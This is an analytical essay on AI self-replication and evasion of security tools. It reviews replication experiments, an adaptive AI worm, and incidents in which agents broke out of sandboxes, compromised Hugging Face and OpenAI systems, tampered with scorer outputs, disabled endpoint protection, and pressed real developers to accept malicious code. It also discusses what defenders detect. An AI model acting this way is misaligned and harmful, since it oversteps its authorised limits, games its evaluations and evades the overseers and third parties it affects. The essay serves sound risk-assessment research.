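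Air and colleagues acknowledge that the targets lacked the defences of a real deployment, such as web firewalls, limits on repeated requests, intrusion detection and EDR. The agents also received the target's address and could obtain the login details they needed more easily than usual. The success rates therefore don't show whether the agents could evade defences. They do suggest that a capable agent with undisturbed control of a suitable machine can install a copy of itself without much difficulty.

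Replication can continue only if each copy can make another. In further tests with Qwen3.5-122B, copies produced another working copy on a second target in 9% of runs and on a third in 6%, again excluding refusals. Combined with the original 19%, this gives roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of three successive copies if each has one attempt. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B did better in a separate demonstration. From a single prompt, it copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, without human help. The researchers had prepared all the machines and arranged for each copy to find the next target, so the demonstration shows that such a chain is possible but not how often one would succeed.

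### Spreading through a network

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested replication on a larger scale in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. A worm is a program that spreads by copying itself from one machine to another, and theirs used an open-weight model to decide how to proceed on each machine. They ran it 15 times, for seven days each, in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. On average, it gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and started a copy of itself on 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations.

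The network had no endpoint detection, antivirus or active firewall. Every machine had at least one planted vulnerability, and any machine could reach any other. Guan and colleagues deliberately left out features that would have helped the worm hide, and they report that it left consistent traces that monitoring tools could find. The experiment therefore measured how well an agent spreads when nobody is trying to stop it.

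The copies were also less independent than those in the Palisade study. In the main runs, they all used a shared pool of GPUs that the researchers provided, so a copy didn't have to set up its own model. Guan and colleagues tested this separately on machines that had GPUs, where the worm set up its model and started a copy in 22 of 32 attempts (69%).

Only 44% of the worm's attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, but it still spread widely because later copies could retry machines that earlier copies had failed to take over. On a monitored network, each failed attempt might have raised an alert, so retrying could have helped defenders find the worm.

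The worm was also slow, taking about five days to reach half the network. The number of infected machines grew roughly linearly at first, not exponentially, and then levelled off. Guan and colleagues point out that the slow spread gives defenders more time to respond than a conventional worm does, though faster models and hardware would shorten that time.

### Moving very large files

A common-sense objection to all these scenarios is that copying a model means moving a very large file, which is conspicuous. The weights that Opus 4.6 installed take up about 119 gigabytes, and Barnett puts those of the top open models at around a terabyte. At 100 megabits per second, the smaller file would take more than two and a half hours to transfer and the larger one about 22 hours. Network monitoring tools would record either transfer, and evading the EDR on the machines involved wouldn't erase that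 record. Air and colleagues list large transfers and unusual GPU use among the signs that could reveal a self-replicating agent.

One reply is that capable models are getting smaller. In the Palisade tests, Qwen3.6-27B produced working copies more often than the much larger Qwen3.5-122B. If the smaller model's weights took up about one byte per parameter, as the larger model's did, they would total about 27 gigabytes, and the same connection could transfer them in 36 minutes.

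Large transfers are also routine on machines that people rent to run AI models. In some of the Palisade runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public repository, instead of copying them from the original machine. Nobody had suggested this. With this approach, no large file has to leave the original machine, and the download looks like any other customer's.

These replies are strong for an open-weight model on rented hardware, but weaker for one on a stolen server in an ordinary office, where a download of 100 gigabytes followed by days of heavy GPU use would be unusual. They don't apply to a closed model's first escape, because its weights are in no public repository and its developer can watch for any transfer of that size. A closed model could install an open one elsewhere, but that wouldn't copy its own abilities. Once its own weights were outside, however, it could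 make later transfers between machines it already controlled.

Air and colleagues argue that defenders may be too slow even when the signs are visible. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while the security company Mandiant has reported that organisations take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. That median covers all intrusions, including very quiet ones, so it is a poor estimate of how long a huge unexplained data transfer would go unnoticed. Still, a single copy could be finished well before an analyst looked at the alert.

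### Lasting and resisting removal

Researchers have tested the last two stages least. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes a mild version of such a test, in which an agent must keep a service running while an automated process periodically shuts parts of it down. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) reports a similar test. One agent responded to the threat of termination by launching a complete new copy of the service. Others kept repeating a strategy that had stopped working, or launched many more copies than they needed.

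According to Air and colleagues, more than half of the models in the Agent Matrix tests attempted replication under such pressures. The agents' job was to maintain the service, not to replicate, so this is evidence of a propensity to replicate under particular conditions. It is only weak evidence that a copy could survive a real attempt at removal, because an automated process that shuts down services on a schedule does not search for hidden copies, change passwords, or call the cloud provider.

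Claims about how hard it would be to remove a self-replicating AI go well beyond what the tests showed. Landymore, in *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, quotes Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, as saying that the world is rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. Palisade's longest chain reached three new machines, all prepared in advance, and its paper describes suitable targets as scarce. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes the experiment better, presenting it more as a glimpse of how AI hacking tools are developing than as a sign of AI breaking loose.

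The worry still has a sound argument behind it. If every copy has its own weights and can make more copies, defenders can't stop the spread by shutting down one central machine. Guan and colleagues add that surviving copies could reinfect cleaned machines. Barnett argues that verifying that every copy of a model has been deleted may be infeasible because weights are so easy to copy.

But defenders don't have to find every file, because weights on a disk do nothing until someone runs them. Defenders can halt a copy by cutting off its GPUs, accounts or money. Shutting down a server stops the copies on it, and shutdowns fail to contain the spread only if the system makes new copies faster than defenders remove old ones. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) therefore goes too far in arguing that shutting down servers becomes ineffective once a system can replicate reliably. None of these experiments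 pitted a self-copying agent against people trying to remove it, so they don't measure how quickly defenders could remove copies.

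## What agents did when they met real defences

In July 2026, security staff at two companies had to remove OpenAI's AI agents from working networks, which no replication experiment had required. The agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and into parts of OpenAI's own research network. The incident was not a planned test of evasion, so it had no pass criterion or fixed number of attempts. But unlike most tests, it involved people who read alerts and removed intruders.

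### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a particular software vulnerability to retrieve a hidden flag. The agents worked in a sandbox that OpenAI had designed to keep them off the open internet, and without the filters that stop dangerous cyber activity in its products. A research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release did most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol had a smaller role. OpenAI calls the intrusion an unintended by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the benchmark.

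Some of the benchmark's 898 tasks were probably impossible, and 198 have never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents that got stuck began leaving messages for each other on an internal service for installing software. They used flaws in that service to reach the internet, where they found login details belonging to Hugging Face users. By 11 July they were running their own commands on Hugging Face's production systems.

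In under 13 hours, the agents went from access to one worker (a program that processes users' datasets) to administrative access in several clusters of machines. They eventually ran code on 41 workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

Published figures for the intrusion differ, mostly because they count different things. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, between 9 and 13 July. But Hugging Face also wrote that the agent spent roughly two and a half days inside its systems, according to skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline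 of the intrusion* explain the difference. The agents took 4,914 of these actions on 9 and 10 July, while they were still leaving the sandbox and scouting. They took the other 12,699 from 11 to 13 July, the dates OpenAI gives for the compromise.

Hugging Face described a single autonomous agent, probably because, from outside, hundreds of agents sharing accounts and tools look much like one intruder. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, could see more because OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they count about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

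| Account | Dates in July | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, quoted by Schneier on Security | 9–13 | About 17,600 actions, recovered from logs in a sandbox that the agents used |
| Wijk and colleagues | 8–13 | About 1,200 agents, which exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files |
| OpenAI | 11–13 | 41 Hugging Face workers on which agents ran code |

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the outside review covered 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give 26 June as the formal start, but they reviewed almost nothing from before 7 July. Their figures therefore leave out most of the earlier trouble at OpenAI and everything after 13 July.

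### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face caught the intruders fairly quickly. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July, about two days after they first ran a command there. Mandiant's median time to detect an intrusion is 10 days. Hugging Face's monitoring uses a language model to sort security signals, and several signals together revealed the break-in. The agents had arrived on a Saturday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend delayed its response somewhat.

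OpenAI had more warning but responded more slowly. On 26 June, agents in an earlier ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the internal software service, and a monitoring tool raised an alert about agent activity the next day. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation and advised that the run could continue. Among the four grades of evasion, this was close to an ignored action, although someone read the alert and misjudged it. The agents kept their access until 5 July. By then they had overloaded the service, and a second alert led responders to discover the compromise. The responders took the service offline and cancelled the agents' credentials.

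OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet. OpenAI did not detect this second round until 19 July, 11 days after it began and three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's report that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

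Whether the agents survived the clean-up of 5 July depends on whether new runs of the same model count as survival. Responders had repaired the service and closed the old way in, but they had not changed the research model that kept attacking it. That model had been in training while agents had a message board and unintended internet access, and in the runs of 8 July its agents soon re-created both.

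On 19 July, agents running a different research model found key material that earlier agents had left behind in their break-in and used it to regain administrator access. Responders acted quickly this time, and in the first hours of 20 July they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. The outcome fits METR's May 2026 judgement that agents could begin a small unauthorised deployment inside an AI company but would probably fail under active investigation.

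OpenAI took longer to find every running version of the research model. It reported that the whole model family had been shut down by 23 July, then found another version, which had little traffic, and stopped it on 29 July. There is no suggestion that anyone was hiding that version, so a copy that an agent had hidden might take even longer to find.

### Persistence without copying

During the intrusion, the agents installed a small control program on Hugging Face's workers. This let them keep using several workers at once, sending commands and collecting the results. Hugging Face noted that the control channel could move between public services by itself. The agents also took over a sandbox that someone else had rented from a cloud provider and used it as a base for the attack without paying for it.

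This is persistence in the ordinary security sense, but not replication as Pan and colleagues define it. The models were running on OpenAI's computers, and the control programs could do little without the models' instructions. Nobody has reported that an agent copied a model's weights to Hugging Face or anywhere else.

The agents had enough time to copy themselves, since a copy took an hour at most in Palisade's tests and they had about two days. They may have lacked access to the weights or a suitable machine, but a simpler explanation is that they had no reason to copy themselves. Hugging Face believed that they wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think that they were mainly looking for clues about how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Neither purpose requires an agent to outlast its own run. To gather information for the others, some agents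 even took part in experiments that crashed or ended their own runs, which is hard to reconcile with a drive to survive.

Scores for single agents would have given little warning of the intrusion. GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly half of its attempts at Irregular's evasion tasks, but a group of hundreds can succeed even if most of its agents fail. If each of 700 independent agents had a 1% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed about 99.9% of the time. The agents in the intrusion were not independent, and sharing what worked probably helped them further. But every failure can leave a trace, and Hugging Face found the intrusion by connecting separate signals.

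OpenAI concludes that agents can successfully attack "hardened production environments". The word "hardened" seems to overstate the target's defences, because the agents got in with exposed login details and through flaws in how Hugging Face processed datasets. The incident is therefore compatible with Irregular's finding that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

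### AISI's incident on the live internet

AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a smaller case. Agents had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a flag. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

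Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5, so the total makes the behaviour look more widespread than it was. That agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press for its approval. Agents running Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, spread over 9 of 43 runs, and an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run out of 35. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used.

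According to OpenAI (2026), the task prompt named the networks agents could attack and several systems they could not, but it did not explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI doesn't consider this a full explanation, because agents in some other runs behaved the same way with the right instructions. It is also unclear what the agents believed about their targets. In reasoning quoted in iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, one agent judged that the code-hosting site GitHub was probably real but seems to have decided that the developers there were part of the test.

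Several defences worked, though none was designed to monitor this evaluation. A maintainer of the software project refused the malicious code, and a member of the public opened suspicious code only in a secure, isolated environment. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. The agent's method of getting around some of GitHub's restrictions had set off the alert. Evading one defence can therefore make an agent easier for another to detect, an effect that tests against one product at a time, such as BypassGym, cannot measure.

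The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, so detection may have taken up to three days. AISI stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. It reports no copying of a model and no attempt to break out of the sandbox.

AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It said in August that it was also adding finer network controls to its cyber ranges, monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions during a run, and checks that the intended solution to each task works. On 1 October, AISI published an update on its security changes and the remaining work. Live monitoring could also help evasion research by supplying the alert counts that most published tests lack.

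### What the detection tools recorded in AISI's staging exercise

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, published three weeks before that incident, reports the planned exercise in which agents attacked a staging copy of AISI's own systems. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and had to reach information that a researcher should not be able to read. One model found a route that combined five steps, using less than £150 of tokens.

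A basic commercial alerting system did not flag any of the autonomous agents' activity as a security event. A more advanced system, which combines scans of the cloud environment with a small sensor on each machine, flagged some of the aggressive behaviour as anomalous, such as repeated attempts to obtain credentials and unexpected network traffic.

The exercise therefore supports opposite conclusions depending on the system. BypassGym's results also varied sharply by product. AISI does not say how many alerts there were, and the goals it lists for the agents do not include staying unnoticed. An agent trying to avoid detection might have made fewer of the repeated attempts that exposed these agents. The exercise also did not test the agents against responders, so it provides evidence about detection but not about removal.

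### An office agent that switched off its protection

All these agents had instructions to attack something, even if they chose the wrong targets. Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* describes agents with ordinary office jobs in a simulated company. One agent, which looked after a backup server, received a request to download a file. The file was malware, and Windows Defender, the server's endpoint protection, blocked it. The agent gave itself administrator rights, switched off the protection and finished the download instead of reporting the problem.

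The agent in Irregular's case needed little skill to get past the defence, because it found an administrator's password in a local file. The case is evidence of propensity, because the agent's instructions did not mention security or hacking, and nobody had asked it to do so. BypassGym is a much harder test of capability, since the agent's program has to work while the security product is running.

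The case is weaker evidence of how often agents behave like this. Irregular found offensive behaviour in "a meaningful fraction of runs" across three scenarios, but its summary gives no exact rates. The instructions also urged agents to complete their tasks, a common prompting pattern that Irregular thinks contributed to the behaviour. Switching off a server's protection would also probably attract attention in a firm that monitors its endpoints centrally.

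A model's propensity can change a great deal while its capability stays the same. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the scaffold and system prompt of a commercial product, which presumably left its ability to break in unchanged. These results are preliminary and come from the company's own experiments, but they show that a capability score alone would be a poor predictor of what the model does.

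### Why these cases give no evasion rate

The incidents described here are public only because somebody noticed them, so they can't show how often agents escape notice. If agents had escaped notice in 90 of 100 incidents, the public would know about only the other 10, and anyone who calculated a rate from those would conclude that agents never escape notice.

Searching old records can recover some of the missing cases. OpenAI's investigation found that agents had already used exposed Hugging Face login details in May, during unrelated research. Anthropic searched its transcripts after four incidents in which a partner's misconfigured tests had put Claude models on the open internet. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and a second scan of those found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

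A search like this finds only activity with signs of internet access, and it depends on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found altered tool outputs in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, all apparently small tests of ways to fool the scorer. OpenAI, however, says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs available to its graders and monitors. The two statements may refer to different logs, but investigators would have to establish whether they do before treating a clean transcript as proof that nothing happened.

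Missing safeguards distort any rate in the other direction. The models in the OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic incidents all ran without the cyber filters used in released products, so they probably attacked more often than the same models would in ordinary use. Their behaviour may better indicate what an agent would do if someone deliberately ran it without filters.

The settings also differ too much to combine the results. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which could exchange messages, while AISI ran 122 attempts at one challenge. In a separate test by Irregular, a fictional target shared its name with a real website, and a configuration error had left the test connected to the internet. The model broke into the real site through what OpenAI calls a basic vulnerability, apparently thinking it was part of the exercise. An agent that believes it is in a simulation has little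 reason to hide, so whether it stays unnoticed is weak evidence about how well an agent would hide if it knew its target was real.

AISI's staging exercise comes closest to providing a detection rate, because the testers knew which agents were active and could have compared each action with the alerts it produced. AISI plans to repeat the exercise, and publishing counts of actions and alerts would provide data that incident reports cannot.

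## The argument from evasion to replication danger

Agents can often get a program past an endpoint product, and some can copy a model onto an undefended machine. Anyone who reads an evasion score as a warning about replication has to connect these two findings. The argument that does so has four premises:

1. A dangerous replicator, meaning an AI system that keeps copying itself without permission, must survive on computers that other people watch.
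2. Security tools are a main barrier to surviving there.
3. Evasion evaluations measure the ability to get past that barrier.
4. The other abilities that replication requires already exist or will soon.

If all four premises are true, a rising evasion score signals rising danger. Because the conclusion is only about a signal, the premises have to hold often enough that danger is more likely when the score is higher, but not in every case.

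### Surviving on computers that others watch

An AI system that spreads without authorisation owns no computers, so every machine it uses belongs to somebody with a reason to look after it. Hugging Face noticed the intruding agents and cut them off after about two days.

Rented hardware is a harder case. An agent might earn money honestly, rent a server, keep to the provider's terms and start one copy of itself. It could choose not to install EDR on that server. Providers usually check their customers, but some may ask for very little information. Bankless, a cryptocurrency newsletter, describes a marketplace that sells Linux servers and access to AI models for stablecoins (digital tokens tied to an ordinary currency), with no account or identity check. The company behind the marketplace also publishes a template for an agent that stops running when its balance reaches zero. This shows what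 the company designed its service to do, but it isn't evidence that any agent has covered its own costs for long.

A defender of the argument can reply that someone is still watching, because the seller owns the servers and can switch them off. That is true if "watching" includes reading bills and complaints. But such a seller doesn't watch through EDR, so this broad meaning supports the claim that the computers are watched while undermining the claim that security tools are the main barrier. The argument works only if both claims are about the same kind of watching.

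One could also reply that a system that pays for its rented server and harms nobody isn't dangerous. It might become dangerous later, for instance by attacking other organisations from that server. Its ability to evade their defences would then affect how much harm it could do more than whether it survived.

The claim about watched computers is stronger when a person starts an open-weight model on purpose. Air and colleagues treat this as a separate threat from an AI system that replicates on its own initiative, and the model needs fewer abilities because the person can supply the first server, the money and the instructions. Experts who spoke to Live Science were more worried about criminals using agents to automate known hacking techniques than about AI acting outside human control. If such an agent spreads by taking over strangers' machines, it faces their defences from the first machine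 onwards.

In that case, though, the agent's own evasion score may understate the danger, because its operator can practise in private and give it a program that already works. Guan and colleagues point out that an AI company's refusals and usage limits have no effect on a model that runs entirely on stolen hardware.

### Security tools as a main barrier

The best support for this premise is that unmodified hostile programs usually fail against security products. When Yuan and colleagues ran ready-made programs on protected machines, the programs failed in 15 of 18 tests. On a larger scale, *Modeling infection methods of computer malware in the presence of vaccinations* (2019) fits an epidemic model to a year of malware data from a major antivirus vendor, treating antivirus software as a vaccine. The model estimates how many machines a malicious program would infect if antivirus software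 did not block it.

An intruder can look for machines that don't run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software. Many cameras, printers and other small devices can't run it. They also can't run a capable language model, but copies of the worm built by Guan and colleagues got around this by sending their queries to a model on a machine with a GPU. A few powerful machines could therefore direct many weak ones. How much EDR hinders replication then depends on how well owners protect the GPU machines, and Palisade's experiments can't show how many of those run EDR.

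An unprotected device may still be on a monitored network, where its repeated messages to a GPU machine would pass through the network monitor. This is a fair reply, but it again changes the barrier at issue, from endpoint software to network monitoring.

Cloud account checks are a different kind of barrier. All seven models that attempted UK AISI's *RepliBench* completely failed its simulated identity check. AISI concluded that the models would face significant obstacles in the traditional financial system without human helpers. The identity check result is probably out of date, because image generation improved soon after the tests and AISI expected scores on this task to rise substantially.

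An agent might also avoid the check. The same models handled cryptocurrency transactions well. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026) reports that people already use crypto tokens to buy and sell AI computing power, and that software carries out financial transactions with no human involved. Skill at getting programs past EDR does not help an agent pass the check or avoid it.

Security tools are therefore a main barrier on one route to replication, which is taking over machines whose owners protect them. That route still matters because organisations with valuable hardware have good reasons to protect it.

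### What the tests capture

BypassGym is the best evidence for this premise because it uses real security products and requires a working program. The objection is that a pass shows only that a product didn't block the program, while a replicator has to avoid removal.

One reply is that a program can't survive an investigation if a security product blocks it immediately. A test of blocking can therefore work as a filter, because a model that keeps failing it after a serious effort is unlikely to survive an investigation by the same means.

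The other reply is that a score can rank models correctly even if it overstates what they can all do. If models that are better at staying unblocked are also better at outlasting responders, a rising score would track the ability that matters. This is plausible, but showing it would require putting the same models through tests of blocking, detection and removal and comparing the rankings, which neither Yuan and colleagues nor Irregular has done. The rankings might differ, because an agent could be very good at writing programs and still behave conspicuously once one was running.

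### The other abilities

Evidence for the remaining premise has become much stronger in the past year. In Palisade's tests, the best model broke into an undefended machine and set up a working copy of an open-weight model in 81% of runs. Guan and colleagues also tested their worm on flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after its model's training data ended. When given the public advisories, the worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts on the three affected machines. An agent therefore doesn't have to rely on old flaws that careful owners have already fixed.

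A model that could evade every security product still couldn't replicate without finding a suitable GPU. It could gain undetected access to a thousand office computers but be unable to run on any of them. It might leave a small control program on each, as the agents did at Hugging Face, but the model itself would stay on its original hardware, where one person could switch it off. A closed model would also have to obtain its own weights, and UK AISI found that models still struggled with the more realistic defences around weights.

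Air and colleagues expect the hardware problem to shrink because capable models are getting smaller and organisations are installing more GPUs. Their best-performing open-weight model is already in the size range that the research group Epoch AI considers suitable for a top consumer graphics card.

This reply is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the words "or will soon". If suitable hardware is the last requirement to be met, evasion scores could rise for two years while the danger hardly changed. The danger could then increase sharply even if the scores stayed flat.

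### A simple growth model

A small calculation shows how these abilities combine. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Let *R* be the number of new copies that each copy produces, counting only those that last long enough to copy themselves in turn:

*R* = *n* × *q* × *e*

Here *n* is the number of targets that a copy tries, *q* is the chance that a target has usable hardware and the copy can break into it, and *e* is the chance of evading removal long enough to copy. Each generation of copies is larger than the last if *R* is above 1 and smaller if *R* is below 1. The table shows the average result after ten generations, starting from 100 copies.

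| Targets tried, *n* | Usable and breachable, *q* | Evades removal, *e* | *R* | Copies after ten generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | About 11 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 1.12 | About 311 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.056 | None |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 | None |

With *q* at 0.2, a moderate improvement in evasion is enough to make the agent population grow instead of dying out. If *q* is 0.01, *R* stays below 1 even with perfect evasion. How much an evasion score matters therefore depends on two numbers that evasion tests don't measure.

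Research on computer viruses has long used similar formulas. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* uses the basic reproductive number from the study of disease, which is the expected number of new infections that a single infection causes. In that model, defenders remove an infected machine by patching or disconnecting it. *Limiting Self-Propagating Malware Based on Connection Failure Behavior through Hyper-Compact Estimators* (2016) describes worms that try internet addresses at random. Their early growth rate, an older counterpart to the product of *n* and *q*, is the rate at which they try addresses multiplied by the share of addresses that lead to a vulnerable machine. Defenders can therefore slow a worm by limiting how many addresses it can try, which gives them more time to respond even if no endpoint product recognises it.

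The experiment by Guan and colleagues gives a rough estimate of *q* in a setting that strongly favoured the worm. The worm took control in 44% of its attempts and then installed a copy on 88% of the machines it controlled, so *q* was about 0.39. Nobody removed any copies, so *e* was close to 1, and each copy needed to try only three targets for *R* to exceed 1. If each copy had tried ten, defenders would have had to remove about three-quarters of the copies before those copies could spread to keep *R* from exceeding 1. But every machine in that network had a planted vulnerability. On the open internet *q* would be far lower, especially for machines with suitable GPUs.

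Using a published evasion score as *e* would be a mistake. Irregular's score for GPT-5.6 Sol is 56%, and 79% of BypassGym runs ended in a pass. Using 79% would give an *R* of 1.58 in the first two rows of the table. But a BypassGym program has to last only a little over 80 seconds, while a copy in Palisade's tests needed 30 to 60 minutes to make another, even with a target ready. The chance of lasting that long while people are trying to remove the copy could be much lower.

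The three factors also affect one another. A copy that tries more targets produces more activity for defenders to detect, so *e* tends to fall as *n* rises. *q* also falls as copies use up the easy targets. *Resilience of Networks to Spreading Computer Viruses* (2024) accordingly treats the reproduction number as declining during an outbreak, which eventually ends once the number drops below 1.

Removal can also limit a population without ending it. *AgentWorm* (2026) projects the spread of malicious instructions between connected AI agents, which differs from copying model weights. It multiplies five connections per cycle by the chance that an attack succeeds, which gives reproduction numbers of 2 for the most resistant model it reports and 4.2 for a very compliant one. If operators clean up 5% of infected agents in each cycle, about 95% of agents running the most resistant model end up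 infected. If they clean up 50%, the infected share settles between 37% and 58%, depending on the model. These projections are simple, but they show why fast removal could be worthwhile even where it can't stop the spread.

### One detection and many copies

The growth model treats each copy's survival as independent of the others'. In practice, copies that use the same evasion method are likely to fail together, because a security vendor that learns to recognise one copy can send an update to every customer.

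The *R* of 1.12 in the table could also arise if, in each generation, defenders had a 44% chance of learning to recognise the method and removing every copy, and a 56% chance of removing none. The average after ten generations would still be 311 copies, but there would be a 0.3% chance of about 100,000 copies and a 99.7% chance of none. A replicator that relies on one effective evasion method would therefore usually disappear quickly, although it might occasionally spread very widely.

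Most of BypassGym's successful programs shared an approach, which suggests that agents' methods could be this similar. But weeks later, vendors still had not stopped most of those programs, and one vendor's update doesn't protect another vendor's customers.

Copies might also differ more than BypassGym's programs did. Air and colleagues observed that agents transferred the model by several methods and configured each new copy differently, and the worm in Guan and colleagues' experiment could change its own code. Whether such differences would prevent detection depends on what defenders look for, since a new folder name would not hide a GPU running at full power all night.

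### Groups of agents that help one another

Another objection to the growth model is that it treats every copy as working alone. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models agents that work together to gain access to new computers. For agents that work alone, its result is much the same as the formula above. The population, whatever its size, grows only if each agent's chance of success is high enough for additions to exceed losses.

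With cooperation, size does matter. Crawley and Tanaka let the chance that a joint attempt succeeds rise with the number of agents *N*:

*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>) × (*N*/*N*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>−β</sup>

Here *p*<sub>0</sub> is the success rate in a test with *N*<sub>0</sub> agents, and β measures how much additional agents help. In the worked example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, while the population needs a success rate of 20% to replace its losses. Cooperation helps only a little (β = 0.035), so doubling the number of agents reduces the chance of failure by only about 2.4%. Even so, the population can sustain itself once it reaches about 463 agents. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see a shrinking population and might wrongly conclude that a larger one would shrink too.

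The threshold is very sensitive to how quickly defenders remove agents. In this example, raising the loss rate by a quarter increases the threshold from 463 agents to about 2,900, while lowering it by a quarter reduces the threshold to about 82. The ability to evade removal could therefore matter more for a cooperating group than the simple formula suggests, at least when the group is close to its threshold.

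Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory and don't claim that any current population of agents is near a threshold. The theory probably makes growth look too easy because it assumes that the share of agents lost in each period stays the same as the population grows. A larger population leaves more traces and gives defenders more reason to act. They suggest letting the loss rate depend on population size, and if it rose quickly enough, the threshold could vanish. The evidence for the benefits of cooperation is also limited. They note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published data on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of at most 16 agents.

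### How much a pass or a failure should count

Suppose that all four premises are roughly true. An evasion test can still be a poor indicator if harmless models also pass it. Call a model dangerous if it could sustain a population of copies against ordinary defences, and harmless if it couldn't. Suppose that dangerous models pass 95% of the time and harmless ones 79%. Both rates are invented, although 79% is also BypassGym's overall pass rate. The evidential weight of each result is then

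pass: 0.95 ÷ 0.79 = 1.2

failure: 0.05 ÷ 0.21 = 0.24

A pass multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by 1.2, and a failure multiplies them by 0.24. A 10% chance of danger before the test becomes about 12% after a pass and a little under 3% after a failure. *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* gives a scale for medical tests on which a ratio of 1.2 is a "minimal" increase in likelihood and 0.24 is a "small" decrease.

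Passing an easy evasion test is therefore weak evidence that a model is dangerous, and passing a harder one could be much stronger evidence. If dangerous models passed the harder test 60% of the time and harmless ones only 5%, a pass would multiply the odds of danger by 12, raising a 10% chance to 57%. A failure would multiply the odds by 0.42, which is less reassuring than a failure on the easy test. A tester who wants strong evidence of both danger and safety may need two tests.

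Repeating an easy test adds little evidence. Five passes would together multiply the odds that a model is dangerous by 2.5 if they were independent, but a model that has evaded one product will often evade a similar one by the same method, whether or not it is dangerous.

According to *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing*, these ratios do not depend on how common a condition is. However, they vary with how each group performs, and AI models change faster than patients do. If harmless models improved until they also passed 95% of the time, the ratio for a pass would be 1, and a pass would not help distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. A general rise in evasion scores can therefore make a high score less informative about any particular model, which is a problem for the argument.

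### When failure is reassuring

The figure of 0.24 for a failure depends on the assumption that dangerous models fail only 5% of the time, which could be wrong in several ways.

A dangerous model may not need the ability the test measures. Suppose that half of all dangerous models would replicate on rented servers and are no better at endpoint evasion than harmless models. On the same test, the dangerous group then passes 87% of the time, and a failure multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by 0.62 instead of 0.24, which removes most of the reassurance.

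The model may also have failed because it didn't try. If dangerous models deliberately held back in one test out of five, they would pass 76% of the time, and a failure would slightly raise the odds of danger. UK AISI saw milder problems of this kind during RepliBench. Some models claimed to have finished tasks without doing anything, and some noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue. A person who starts an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing, so a failure due to refusal gives no reassurance about that case.

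An agent's failure to evade defences is most reassuring when the agent made a serious effort, had at least as much help as it could get outside the laboratory, and could not have replicated without evading them. UK AISI designed RepliBench by working backwards from successful replication to the abilities it requires, using a version of fault tree analysis, which engineers use to trace an accident to its possible causes. UK AISI argues that models that can't do all the component tasks probably can't replicate, but does not claim that models that can do them all could.

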